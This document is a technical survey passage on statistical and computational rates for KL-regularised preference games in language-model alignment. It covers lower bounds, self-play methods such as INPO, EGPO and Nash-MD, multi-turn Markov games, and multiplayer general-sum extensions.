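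### Lower bounds

No one appears to have published a lower bound specific to KL-regularised preference games, but one follows from Zhao and colleagues' lower bound for a single learner.

Suppose each response has a reward between 0 and 1, and

P(a beats b) = 1/2 + (r(a) − r(b))/2.

The game's payoff then separates into one term for each player. Player 1 maximises half its average reward, minus KL(π₁‖π₀)/η, and player 2 does the same with its own policy. A policy's gap in the game is half its loss as a single learner with inverse regularisation strength η/2. A learner that finds a policy with a gap of ε has therefore solved that single-learner problem to accuracy 2ε.

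The feedback differs, because Zhao and colleagues' theorem gives the learner a rating of one response per prompt, while a preference learner sees which of two responses won. But one rating is enough to simulate a comparison. Given responses a and b, toss a fair coin to choose one of them and obtain its rating y, a number between 0 and 1. If the coin chose a, declare a the winner with probability y. If it chose b, declare b the winner with probability y. Overall, a wins with probability

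r(a)/2 + (1 − r(b))/2 = 1/2 + (r(a) − r(b))/2,

as the preference model requires. Any algorithm that solves the game with n comparisons thus gives an algorithm that solves the reward problem with n ratings.

The single-learner bound therefore carries over, and some preference games need at least order

min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · log N

comparisons, where N now counts the reward functions needed to approximate the whole class. After the change of units, the original conditions become η > 8 and ε < 1/512. No algorithm can improve on the linear dependence on η in the fast regime, and none can reach the fast rate while ε is much larger than 1/η. The bound holds for learners that choose their comparisons as well as for those given a fixed dataset.

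Converting a regret bound into a single policy by averaging shows only that regret must be at least of order η log N, without the factor of log T. Ji and colleagues proved that single-learner regret must grow with log T. Their result does not automatically transfer to games, because their learner incurs regret for every response it tries, whereas in most of the game results the learner can explore with the second response without incurring regret.

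Some lower bounds do depend on having an opponent, but they are for games without penalties. *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies games with a strict equilibrium, in which neither player randomises. Its regret bound is logarithmic in T and includes one over the product of two payoff gaps, one for each player's actions. It proves that this product is unavoidable against an adversarial opponent, and concludes that learning in this setting is inherently harder than in self-play. In the hard case, the opponent mixes in a second action for a while before settling on its equilibrium action. A preference learner in self-play controls both policies, so it never faces such an opponent.

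The transferred bound uses only transitive preferences, so it cannot show whether cycles make learning harder. With K unrelated responses to one prompt, transitive preferences of this kind have K − 1 free parameters, while general preferences have K(K − 1)/2. The lower bound grows roughly like ηK, while OMG's fast upper bound grows like the square of the number of pairs, which is 45² = 2,025 for ten responses. The true growth could be close to the lower bound, because a given policy's gap depends only on how often each of the K responses beats it.

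Lee and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension is of order d, up to logarithms, for rewards that are linear in d features, but at least d(d − 1)/2 times a logarithm for bilinear preferences with a linear link. The second result holds even if the preferences contain only one cyclic pattern. With 4,096 features, d(d − 1)/2 is more than eight million. Regret bounds that use the eluder dimension, including Wu and colleagues', therefore cannot improve when the cyclic structure is simple. Lee and colleagues' explore-then-commit algorithm can exploit that structure, so the larger eluder dimension does not prove that cyclic preferences require more comparisons.

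## Do self-play training methods inherit the fast rate?

Self-play inherits the fast rate if it runs for long enough, but the number of updates proven sufficient can grow as the square of the number of comparisons. The fast-rate theorems assume an oracle that returns the exact equilibrium π̂ of the estimated game. Practical methods update a policy step by step and stop at some π_T near π̂. By the earlier argument for a solver that stops early, the gap of π_T in the true game is at most 2δ + 2ηe², where δ is the gap of π_T in the estimated game and e is the largest error in the estimated win rates against π_T. More updates reduce δ, the optimisation error, but only more or better comparisons reduce e.

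### Self-play on a fitted model

Zhang and colleagues pair their offline theorem with an algorithm that needs no oracle. It fits the preferences P̂ once by least squares, starts both players at the reference policy π₀, and repeats the update

π_{t+1}(a) ∝ π_t(a)^(1−w) · [π₀(a) · exp(η · P̂(a beats π_t))]^w, with w = 2/(t+2).

The expression in square brackets is the best response to π_t, up to normalisation. Each update therefore moves the log-probabilities a fraction w of the way towards the best response. The first update (t = 0) moves them all the way, the second two-thirds of the way and the third halfway. With w fixed at 1, the method would be plain best-response iteration, which can spiral away from the equilibrium when η is large. If P̂ is skew-symmetric, both players make identical updates, so the learner needs to store only one policy.

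In the circle of three responses with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and η = 6, four updates give probabilities of about 0.534, 0.159 and 0.307. The equilibrium probabilities are 0.538, 0.162 and 0.300.

The proof first shows that π_T approaches π̂. In win-probability units, KL(π̂‖π_T) is at most 2η²/(T+1). (For the four updates above, this bound is 14.4 and the true value is about 0.00015, so actual convergence can be much faster.) The proof then shows that the gap changes by at most a constant times the distance between two policies. Distance is of the order of the square root of the KL divergence, which gives

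gap ≤ order of η/√T + (η + η³) · C · log(N/δ₀)/n,

where C is the unilateral coverage constant, N is the number of candidate preference functions and δ₀ is the failure probability.

The second term is the fast statistical rate. Ignoring C and the logarithm, the first term falls below it only after about n² updates when η is at most 1, or n²/η⁴ when η is large enough for the cubic term to dominate. A weaker penalty lowers this threshold only because it makes the statistical bound worse. Reaching a fixed accuracy ε takes on the order of η²/ε² updates, so a weaker penalty requires more of them.

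With the constants in the proof, the optimisation term for a one-sided gap is 3η/√(T+1). At η = 1, it falls to 0.01 after 90,000 updates and to 0.001 after 9 million. In the earlier example with C = 5 and 1,000 candidates, the statistical term reached the same levels after about 250,000 and 2.5 million comparisons. Reducing both terms tenfold therefore requires about ten times as many comparisons but a hundred times as many updates.

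### Removing the square root

The square root comes from the proof technique, which bounds the gap in the estimated game linearly in the distance from π̂. That gap is zero at π̂ and never negative, so it is flat there, and at small distances it is proportional to the distance squared.

For one prompt, the flatness follows from a short calculation. Let M̂ be the estimated table of preference margins. An opponent who best-responds to π in the estimated game gains

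δ(π) = [log Σₐ π₀(a) exp(η(M̂π)(a)) + KL(π‖π₀)]/η.

Rewrite both terms relative to π̂, using its equilibrium formula. The parts linear in π − π̂ cancel by skew-symmetry. What remains is KL(π‖π̂)/η plus at most η/8 times the squared range of M̂(π − π̂). That range is no larger than the distance between the policies, whose square is at most twice the KL divergence. Hence

**δ(π) ≤ (1/η + η/4) · KL(π‖π̂).**

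Zhang and colleagues bound the divergence in the other direction, KL(π̂‖π_T). They also prove that every policy the algorithm visits stays within a factor of e^η of the reference policy, so reversing the direction multiplies the divergence by at most 1 + 2η. The optimisation error is then at most 2η(1 + 2η)(1 + η²/4)/(T+1). Measuring e against π⋆ instead of π_T adds another term of order 1/T. The number of updates therefore needs to grow only in proportion to n.

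A linearly convergent solver needs even fewer updates. Each update shrinks the error by a constant factor, so the number of updates grows like log n. The estimated game is a known table, and the algorithm in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* converges linearly on any such table. The table below compares the number of updates each bound requires, assuming three responses in the EGPO row.

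| Bound on the optimisation error | η = 1, error 0.01 | η = 1, error 0.001 | η = 10, error 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, as published | 90,000 | 9 million | 900 million |
| Self-play, using the flatness at π̂ | 750 | 7,500 | 11 million |
| EGPO on the estimated table | 54 | 71 | 928 |

The last two rows measure the gap in the estimated game, which may add twice its size to the gap in the true game. EGPO's advantage also depends on the number of responses K. Its step size must be at most 1/(1/η + 2K + 1), so the number of updates grows like ηK. For a language model, K is far too large for this bound to be useful.

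The difference matters more online, because greedy sampling and related algorithms call the oracle in every round. For the regret to stay logarithmic, the optimisation error in round t must be about 1/t. If each round starts from scratch, the published self-play bound requires order t² updates in round t, and order T³ over T rounds. The flatness argument reduces the total to order T², and a linearly convergent solver reduces it to order T log T. Starting each round from the previous solution should help, but none of these bounds accounts for it.

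### What the methods guarantee with exact win rates

Most earlier analyses of self-play assume that the learner is given the true win rate of each response against the current policy, so their convergence rates are measured in updates rather than comparisons. If the win rates are wrong, linear convergence takes the learner quickly to the wrong policy.

Nash-MD, from Munos and colleagues, differs from the update above in one respect: the opponent is a blend of π_t and π₀ instead of π_t itself. With step size α, one update satisfies

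KL(π⋆‖π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − α/η) · KL(π⋆‖π_t) + 2α².

A constant step size therefore gives linear convergence down to a floor of about 2ηα. Shrinking the step size over time removes the floor but slows convergence to the 1/T rate given earlier. The constant in that rate does not depend on how small the reference probabilities are, unlike the constant in an earlier self-play guarantee that Munos and colleagues cite.

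*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO) uses the same update as Zhang and colleagues' algorithm and, for its last-policy guarantee, the same step sizes. It proves that the average policy has a gap of order 1/√T and that KL(π⋆‖π_T) is of order 1/T. Both results assume that the log-ratio between each policy and π₀ stays bounded, which *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* notes had not been verified. For the 1/T result, Zhang and colleagues later proved that the log-ratio never exceeds η, which makes INPO's bound 32η²/(T+1).

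INPO's language-model experiments use only three iterations, too few for this bound to be very informative. After three updates, the bound is 6.4η². The reference policy's divergence from the equilibrium is at most η/2, so the bound guarantees an improvement over the reference policy only if η is below about 0.08.

EGPO takes two half-steps per update. It first makes a trial move towards the best response to π_t, then returns to π_t and makes the real move using win rates against the trial policy. Anticipating the opponent's next policy counteracts the tendency to circle around the equilibrium. With exact win rates, each update multiplies the KL divergence by at most 1 − α/η. In simulations on small games, the gap fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, as the theorem predicts. EGPO's lead over the other methods was largest at η = 100, the weakest penalty tested.

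### What happens when win rates are noisy

EGPO is also guaranteed to converge linearly when every estimated win rate has noise of variance σ², but only to within an error proportional to σ². This implies a fast rate in the number of comparisons, although the paper does not state it.

Suppose the learner estimates every response's win rate at each half-step from m fresh comparisons against the current policy. Then σ² is at most 1/(4m), so the floor falls like 1/m. Reaching an expected gap of ε requires m of order 1/ε and order log(1/ε) updates, or about (1/ε) · log(1/ε) comparisons in total. For three responses and η = 1, the theorem's constants give about 3.9 million comparisons for a one-sided gap of 0.01 and 50 million for 0.001, a 13-fold increase, compared with a hundredfold increase under a slow rate. However, the total grows roughly like η³K⁴, and the learner must query every response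 at every step, so the result is limited to small games.

Tiapkin and colleagues analyse a self-play policy gradient method that is closer to language-model training. It draws two responses from the current policy, obtains a comparison, and adjusts the policy's parameters to favour the winner, with a correction for the KL penalty. Apart from clipping of extreme values, these updates match those of Online IPO, a training method that fits log-probability ratios to preferences. The method converges linearly with exact gradients, but with sampled comparisons it needs about 1/ε updates for a single prompt and about 1/ε² comparisons, which is a slow rate.

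The rate is slow because update t uses a number of comparisons proportional to t. The best response changes whenever the policy does, so noise in an update also shifts the target, and the proof controls this with growing batches. Over 1/ε updates, the batches total on the order of 1/ε² comparisons. With many prompts, the counts rise to 1/ε² updates and 1/ε⁴ comparisons, because some prompts may have responses with tiny reference probabilities. These responses produce extreme gradient estimates, which the learner cannot clip too tightly. A stronger condition on the reference policy restores 1/ε² comparisons. These are all upper bounds, so they do not rule out a fast rate for policy gradients.

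The theorem also requires a strong enough penalty, though it is unclear whether the method itself needs one or only the proof does. Tiapkin and colleagues avoid this requirement with a proximal-point method, which solves a series of easier games. Each game adds a second KL penalty towards the previous game's solution. If this extra penalty is 1/s times as strong as the original, the KL divergence from equilibrium shrinks by a factor of 1 + s/2 per game, as long as the learner solves each game accurately. At s = 0.2, the combined penalty is six times the original, and a hundredfold reduction takes about 48 games. The method still has the slow rate, because the total number of comparisons is of the same order as before.

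| Method | Exact win rates | Estimated win rates |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | KL of order η²/T | No guarantee |
| INPO | Average policy: gap of order 1/√T; last policy: KL of order η²/T | No guarantee |
| Offline self-play | KL of order η²/T | Order η/√T plus a fast statistical term |
| EGPO | Linear | Linear, to a floor proportional to σ² |
| Self-play policy gradient | Linear, if the penalty is strong | 1/ε² comparisons for one prompt, up to 1/ε⁴ for many |
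| Proximal point | Linear, for any penalty strength | The same order as the policy gradient |

### Convergence without a penalty

Linear convergence is sometimes possible without regularisation. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* analyses optimistic multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of responses that win against the current policy and uses the last round's win rates to predict the next round's. After a burn-in phase, the KL divergence from equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per update. The proof assumes a known preference table and an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability.

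That last assumption is very demanding because it implies that every response wins exactly half the time against the equilibrium. A single response that loses to all the others violates it, and a language model can produce many nonsensical responses that any sensible policy would beat. Even when the assumption holds, the bounds can be loose. In the circle of three responses, starting from probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 with a step size of 2, the burn-in bound is about 16,000 updates if its unspecified constant is set to 1.

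Convergence speed also depends on the preference table, and lower bounds show that some dependence is unavoidable. *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games* (Tsuchiya, 2026) studies players who see the exact expected payoff of every action in each round. For any pair of deterministic algorithms, there is a game with K actions per player and payoffs in [−1, 1] in which the average strategies after T rounds have a two-sided gap of at least (log₂K)/(12T), once T is at least log₂K.

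The proof builds the payoff table while the algorithms run. Each round adds a component that leaves all earlier feedback unchanged but makes the strategies played so far exploitable. Each component uses up about half of the remaining actions, so the construction lasts about log₂K rounds.

Tsuchiya's payoff tables need not be skew-symmetric, but a simple conversion extends the bound to preference games. Let each response be a pair (i, j), a row and a column of the payoff table A, and set

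P((i, j) beats (i′, j′)) = 1/2 + (A(i, j′) − A(i′, j))/4.

Swapping the responses flips the sign of the margin, as required. A policy's one-sided gap is a quarter of the two-sided gap of the row and column strategies it contains. A deterministic self-play method would therefore contradict Tsuchiya's theorem if its average policy converged faster than order (log K)/T on every preference game.

The theorem concerns average strategies, so it does not rule out faster convergence of the last policy. For algorithms that may return any strategy, Tsuchiya proves only that an accuracy of 1/12 or finer requires at least order log K rounds of feedback, a bound that does not grow as ε shrinks. Tsuchiya also cites a 2026 result by Kornowski and Shamir that a deterministic algorithm's output can still have an error of about N^(−3/2) after N queries for exact payoffs. So in large enough games, no deterministic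 method converges linearly at a rate that holds for every payoff table.

With a fixed KL penalty, EGPO's speed depends on η and K but not on the preferences. Using it to approximate the unpenalised equilibrium requires η of order (log K)/ε, and the number of updates is then of order K/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

### From small games to language models

A neural network may not be able to represent π̂ exactly, and its training objective is not convex in its parameters. Tiapkin and colleagues' guarantee includes an extra term for these two problems, which does not shrink with more updates or more comparisons. The other convergence theorems here assume that the learner can adjust the probability of each response separately.

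The preference model can also be misspecified, meaning that the true preferences are not among the learner's candidates. In that case e stops shrinking at some positive value. With an exact solver and e = 0.05, the quadratic bound levels off at 0.00125 for η = 1 and 0.0125 for η = 10. Small misspecification therefore does little harm under a strong penalty, provided that the estimate is skew-symmetric. A judge model biased towards the response shown first violates that condition, which can make the error linear in e. Averaging its outputs over both orders restores the symmetry.

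Sampling in practice also differs from the theory. EGPO's exact update requires pairs of responses drawn uniformly from all possible responses. Its experiments approximate this by sampling from the current model at a high temperature, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each step. Nash-MD needs samples from a blend of two models, which also takes a lot of compute. Tiapkin and colleagues left both methods out of their language-model experiments after estimating that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. INPO samples from its current policy, which takes little compute, but responses that the policy rarely gives then have little influence on training.

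The methods do improve language models. INPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 from 16.0% to 42.6%. A model trained with EGPO beat its reference policy 77% of the time. Nash Prox, Tiapkin and colleagues' practical version of the proximal-point method, replaces the previous game's solution with a moving average of recent model weights, and it beat Online IPO 56% of the time.

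No published language-model experiment appears to measure how the duality gap changes with the number of comparisons, so the fast rate seems to be untested in language models. Win rates are a poor substitute for the gap because it depends on the most damaging opponent. In EGPO's experiments, Magnetic Preference Optimization beat the reference policy about 72% of the time, slightly less often than Nash-MD at about 73%, yet it beat Nash-MD in about 53% of direct comparisons. Testing the rate would mean training models on different numbers of comparisons, then training a new opponent against each one to estimate its gap.

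## Do the results extend to several turns or more than two players?

Researchers have proved fast rates for games with several steps and for games with many players, but most of these theorems need further work before they apply to preference learning. In two-player games with H steps, a learner can achieve logarithmic regret, although the bound grows like H⁷. In one-step games with any number of players, the error can shrink like 1/n, but the equilibrium may be hard to compute. Neither model fits well when a judge compares two finished conversations, but the quadratic gap bound covers that case if the learner knows how users reply.

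### Games with several steps

A Markov game is a series of H one-step games linked by a state. At each step, both players see the state and choose their actions at the same time. The state and the two actions determine the probabilities of the next state and a reward between 0 and 1, which player 1 tries to maximise and player 2 tries to minimise. In a multi-turn conversation, the state is the text so far, an action is a model's next message, and the user's reply helps determine the next state.

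Both players pay a KL penalty at every step, so player 1's value is the average, over all the ways the game can go, of

Σₕ [reward − KL(π₁‖π₀)/η + KL(π₂‖π₀)/η],

with the policies at step h compared in the state reached there.

In a one-step game, player 1 cannot influence player 2's KL penalty, so the penalty cancels whenever a proof compares two policies for player 1. With several steps, player 1's actions affect which states come up, and player 2 may incur a much larger penalty in some states than in others. Suppose η = 1 and, in one state, player 2 always gives a response that its reference policy gives 10% of the time. Player 2's penalty is then log 10, or about 2.3. Player 1 gains 2.3 by moving the game to that state, more than twice the largest reward available in one step.

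A single learner's value never exceeds H, because its only KL term is negative. In the game, the value has no fixed upper limit. Nayak and colleagues bound it by having both players use the equilibrium of an estimated game in each state. A player at such an equilibrium could always avoid the KL penalty by switching to its reference policy, so its penalty never exceeds the number of steps left. These penalties still add up over the remaining steps, so values can be of order H². With H = 10, the rewards total at most 10, but the paper's bound on the values is 100.

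Errors also accumulate, because the learner estimates the long-run payoff of an action by adding its reward to the estimated value of the next state. A mistake about the last step therefore affects the estimates for every earlier step.

### Why ordinary optimism is not enough

Nayak and colleagues extend their one-step algorithm, OMG, to Markov games with Super-Optimistic Markov Game (SOMG). In each iteration, SOMG works backwards from the last step and fits three estimates of the long-run payoffs: a plain one, an inflated one for player 1 and a deflated one for player 2. In each state, it then computes an equilibrium of the plain estimate and each player's optimistic best response, as OMG does. Finally, it plays one episode with each player's best response.

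Let Q be the true long-run payoff of a pair of actions under the current equilibrium policies, Q̄ the plain estimate and Q⁺ the inflated one. Ordinary optimism ensures that Q⁺ is at least as large as the true payoff. The proof of logarithmic regret also needs

Q⁺ − Q̄ ≥ Q̄ − Q,

so that the inflation is at least as large as any overestimate in Q̄. In a one-step game, Q⁺ is simply Q̄ plus a bonus that exceeds the error, and the condition holds automatically. With several steps, Q⁺ and Q̄ come from separate regressions with different targets, so the difference between them is no longer just the bonus.

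Rearranging the condition gives Q⁺ + Q ≥ 2Q̄, so the regression error in Q⁺ counts once and the error in Q̄ counts twice. SOMG therefore adds a "superoptimistic" bonus, which is the ordinary bonus plus twice a bound on the error in Q̄. With this bonus, if the condition holds at one step, it also holds at the step before. The KL penalties of the equilibrium policies cancel, because they appear once in Q⁺, once in Q and minus twice in −2Q̄. SOMG also caps Q⁺ at three times the largest possible value, which is high enough that the cap does not break the condition.

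The extra padding is small compared with the ordinary bonus. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the padding grows like √k·H and the bonus like kH², where k is the number of features.

Nayak and colleagues assume that rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in k known features of the state and the two actions. With high probability, the sum of the two-sided gaps over T episodes is at most of order

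min{ηk³H⁷ log²T, k^1.5 · H³ · √T log T}.

If player 2 has only one possible action, the game becomes a single-learner problem, and the same method gives a bound of ηk³H⁵ log²T. The two-player bound has H⁷ rather than H⁵ because values in the game have a larger range. This makes the bonus grow like H² instead of H, and the logarithmic bound sums the squared bonuses.

The two expressions in the regret bound are equal when √T = ηk^1.5 · H⁴ log T. With k = 3, η = 1 and constants set to 1, the logarithmic bound becomes the smaller one after about 1.4 million episodes for H = 2 and about 2 trillion for H = 10. The true dependence on H may be weaker. Nayak and colleagues note that a more refined bonus could remove a factor of kH² from the logarithmic bound.

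### Learning several steps from fixed data

Chen and colleagues study the offline version, in which the dataset contains n complete episodes. Their method, Regularized Offline Sequential Equilibrium (ROSE), also works backwards. It fits the payoffs of the last step by least squares, solves the regularised game in each state, and adds the value of each solution to the rewards of the step before. It uses no bonuses or pessimism. If the data satisfy unilateral coverage at every step, with constant C, the two-sided gap is at most of order

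(ηH⁵ + η³H⁹) · C · log(N/δ)/n.

The theorem assumes more about the N candidate payoff functions than the one-step results do. The candidates must include the true payoffs and also the correct regression target for every value function the algorithm might produce.

A more serious problem is the side condition 4H²(η + log(1/α)) ≤ 1, where α is the smallest positive probability in the reference policy. No reference policy that leaves anything to learn can satisfy this condition, as the discussion of weak regularisation showed.

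The condition may be an artefact of the proof, since Zhang and colleagues' one-step theorem has no such condition. It includes log(1/α) because the proof uses α to bound the KL penalty at each step. Nayak and colleagues bound the same kind of penalty by the number of steps left. If their bound could replace this one, the condition would become roughly 4ηH²(H + 1) ≤ 1. Some games would satisfy it, but only with very strong penalties. For H = 2, η could be at most 1/48, and the equilibrium would then make no action more than about 4% more likely than the reference policy does.

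Chen and colleagues also propose Sequential Offline Self-play Mirror Descent (SOS-MD), which replaces the exact equilibrium in each state with T updates of the kind used in Zhang and colleagues' offline self-play. This adds an optimisation error of order ηH⁴/√T, so matching the 1/n rate again requires on the order of n² updates per step. The guarantee on the gap depends on the same side condition. The paper's convergence lemma shows, without that condition, that the KL divergence between the estimated equilibrium and the self-play policy is at most 36H²(η + log(1/α))²/(T + 1) in every state.

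### Comparing whole conversations

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024) model a game in which each policy holds its own conversation with a user, starting from the same prompt, and a judge compares the two finished conversations. They argue that judging single turns can be misleading. When a chatbot lacks information, asking for details may be better than answering at once, but a rater cannot tell without seeing how the conversation continues. They prove that the regularised game has a unique equilibrium and that their algorithm converges to it, with convergence measured in the number of updates rather than the number of comparisons.

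We could turn this into a Markov game by including both conversations in the state and setting every reward to zero until the judge's verdict. But policies in a Markov game can depend on the whole state, so each could adapt to the other's conversation. In the circle of three responses, a policy would switch to C if its opponent's conversation was leading to A. A deployed model has no opponent, so the equilibrium of this game is not the policy a developer wants. Hiding each conversation from the other player gives the right game, but SOMG and ROSE cannot solve it, because they solve a separate game in each state that both players observe. Chen and colleagues name multi-turn interaction and tool use as applications of their framework, but their theorem has the same limitation.

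The number of features would also be very large. Suppose a model chooses among 10 messages per turn and a user among 10 replies. After one turn there are 100 possible conversations, so there are 10,000 pairs of conversations, each with 100 pairs of next messages. If the payoffs and transitions are unrelated, k is about a million and k³ is about 10¹⁸.

The four-step proof of the quadratic gap bound offers a more direct route, which treats a finished conversation as a single response. A policy then determines a probability distribution over conversations, and the win probability is linear in each player's distribution. Lang and colleagues prove that the KL penalties summed over turns equal the KL divergence between these distributions, so the penalty is still strongly convex. Finally, a policy can take the whole conversation so far into account. This makes any mixture of two policies' distributions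 the distribution of some third policy, so the set of available distributions is convex. Together with skew-symmetry, this is everything the proof needs. Since π̂ is an exact equilibrium of the estimated game, the sharper form of the bound applies:

**Gap(π̂) ≤ ηe²/2**,

where e is now the worst error in estimating how often π̂ beats any single finished conversation. The number of turns does not appear.

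This argument assumes that the learner knows how users reply, perhaps from a simulator, because computing π̂ requires it. An estimated model of users would add another error that needs its own analysis. Making e small may also take more data, because at each turn the equilibrium can make a message up to exp(η) times as likely as π₀ does. The limit for a whole conversation is then exp(ηH), or about 22,000 for η = 1 and H = 10. If replies are completely predictable, as when a single response is generated token by token, the factors for successive turns largely cancel and the limit returns to exp(η).

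### More than two players

In a general-sum game, one player's gain need not be another's loss. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies one-step games with m players. Each player receives a reward between 0 and 1 that depends on everyone's actions, and has its own KL penalty. At a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise independently.

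Their method, General-sum Anchored Nash Equilibrium (GANE), fits each player's rewards by least squares and returns an equilibrium of the estimated game. The players' possible gains add up to at most order

mη · e^(ηm) · C · log(N/δ)/n.

Here C measures how well the data cover cases where one player deviates in any way while the others follow their reference policies. Developers know the reference policies, so they can check this condition in advance.

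The argument that gave the bound ηe²/2 for preference games does not use the zero-sum property, and it applies to each player separately when the other players' policies are held fixed.

That property matters when the proof replaces the learned policies with fixed ones. In two-player zero-sum games, a stability lemma guarantees that the estimated equilibrium is close to the true one. General-sum games can have several equilibria. Suppose two players choose between responses A and B, each receiving 1 if their choices match and 0 otherwise, with uniform reference policies. In equilibrium at η = 4, they can both choose A 98% of the time, both choose B 98% of the time, or both choose at random. GANE's proof therefore compares each of the other m − 1 players with its reference policy, which adds a factor of e^η per player. For ten players and η = 1, the product is about 8,100.

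The other obstacle is computation, because finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is PPAD-complete. An efficient method would also solve many other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. That result concerns games without penalties, and a strong enough penalty removes the difficulty. If all players switch to their best responses at once, the largest distance between any player's policy and its equilibrium policy shrinks by a factor of at least 2/(η(m − 1)). When η < 2/(m − 1), repeating this step quickly finds the only equilibrium, and the exponential factor from the other players is below e², or about 7.4. In the matching game, this threshold is η = 2, which is also where the extra equilibria appear.

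### An easier equilibrium with a slower rate

For weaker penalties, Chen and Zhang aim for an easier target, a coarse correlated equilibrium. In this setup, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player its own action. The mediator's distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deciding, before hearing its action, to ignore the mediator and use its own policy. The actions may be correlated but need not be, so every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium.

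In General-sum Anchored Mirror Descent (GAMD), each player repeatedly updates its policy against the others' current policies. After T rounds, the mediator picks one round at random, and all players use their policies from that round. Sharing the round number is what correlates their actions. The total gap is at most of order

mη(log T)/T + m · √(e^(ηm) · C · log(N/δ)/n),

plus a smaller term. About √n rounds are enough, but the statistical error shrinks only at the slow rate.

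Chen and Zhang conclude that independence between players, not zero-sum symmetry, produces the fast rate. In their proof, the error in player i's rewards appears twice, with opposite signs. It is averaged once over the actions that the players actually take, and once over the actions that would occur if player i played its estimated best response and the others' actions did not depend on its choice. At an estimated Nash equilibrium, the two distributions are identical, so the averages cancel. When actions are correlated, the distributions differ and an error of order 1/√n can remain.

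A small example supports this explanation. Two players choose A or B, with uniform reference policies, and the learner estimates every reward as 0.5. Player 1 actually receives 0.49 when the choices match and 0.51 when they differ. If a mediator always gives both players the same random choice, the result is a coarse correlated equilibrium of the estimated game. But player 1 would gain 0.01 by ignoring the mediator, however strong the penalty, and halving the error only halves this gain. If the players randomise independently instead, player 1 cannot gain by deviating.

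The fast rate needs the KL penalty as well as independence. In the earlier cycle without penalties, the two players also randomised independently, but halving the error only roughly halved the gap.

GANE's output is a coarse correlated equilibrium, and its gap shrinks like 1/n, so the slow rate is not inherent to coarse correlated equilibria either. The slow rate is only an upper bound from the analysis of GAMD. In the example above, GAMD would never leave the independent uniform policies. When η < 2/(m − 1), repeated best responses reach the fast rate with little computation. For weaker penalties, it is unclear whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the fast rate in every game.

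### Games with a potential

Chen and Zhang's companion paper, *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026), describes an efficient method with independent players and a fast statistical term. A potential function Φ assigns one number to each combination of policies. A game is an α-potential game if, whenever one player changes its policy, the change in that player's payoff differs from the change in Φ by at most α. This α is different from the one in ROSE's condition. If all players share one reward, that reward minus everyone's penalties is a potential with α = 0.

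In Offline Potential Mirror Descent (OPMD), each player improves its own policy separately, and the algorithm returns the policies from one randomly chosen round. The expected total gap is at most of order

m^1.5/√T + mα + mη · e^(η(m−1)) · C · log(N/δ)/n.

The last term shrinks at the fast rate, which fits the explanation based on independence. Making the first term equally small takes about n² rounds, and no amount of data or computation reduces mα.

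Every finite game is an α-potential game for some α, but cyclic preferences make α large. In the circle with two-thirds win rates, let player 1 start with B and player 2 with A. Player 1 switches to A, player 2 to C, player 1 to B, and player 2 back to A. These moves raise the mover's win probability by 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3, a total of 1. The players are back where they started, so Φ and the penalties have not changed overall. The four discrepancies must therefore add up to 1, and α is at least 1/4. The bias term 2α is then at least 0.5, while keeping the reference policy of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 at η = 6 gives a two-sided gap of only about 0.01. OPMD's guarantee is informative for preference games only when the preferences are close to differences between scores, and such preferences don't need to be modelled as a game.

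### Several annotators

A two-player game can model several annotators. If a randomly chosen annotator judges each comparison, P is the average of the annotators' preferences. This average is still skew-symmetric, so the two-player theorems apply unchanged.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, instead train several policies against one another. Their guarantees assume that all players share one preference function, and are stated in terms of the number of updates rather than comparisons. If the players share a preference function and each player's payoff is its average win rate against the others, the same cancellation as in the stability lemma shows that the only equilibrium has every player using the two-player policy π⋆.

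When players have different judges, the payoffs no longer add up to a constant. The paper reports experiments for this case but no guarantee. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (November 2026) notes that formal guarantees for it are still lacking.

GANE's theorem does appear to provide a statistical guarantee. Let player i's reward be the probability, averaged over the other players, that judge i prefers player i's response to theirs. The learner picks another player at random and asks judge i to compare the two responses. The outcome is a noisy reward with the right average, as the theorem requires. Because each comparison involves only one opponent, fitting each judge's pairwise preferences directly should also reduce the exponential factor from e^(η(m−1)) to e^η.

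The equilibrium is easier to analyse when the judges mostly agree. If any two judges' win probabilities for the same pair of responses differ by at most κ, the argument behind the stability lemma still shows that the equilibrium is unique for η < 2/κ. For example, if κ = 0.1, η can take any value below 20. However, the equilibrium has one policy per judge, so a developer who wants a single model still has to decide how to combine the policies.

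| Result | Multi-turn preferences | Annotators with separate policies |
|---|---|---|
| SOMG | Only if each policy can see the other's conversation | Not covered |
| ROSE and SOS-MD | The same limitation, plus the side condition | Not covered |
| Quadratic gap bound for whole conversations | Covered if the learner knows how users reply | Not covered |
| GANE | One step only | Covered, given an exact equilibrium |
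| GAMD | One step only | Covered, at the slow rate and with correlated policies |
| OPMD | One step only | Informative only if α is small |
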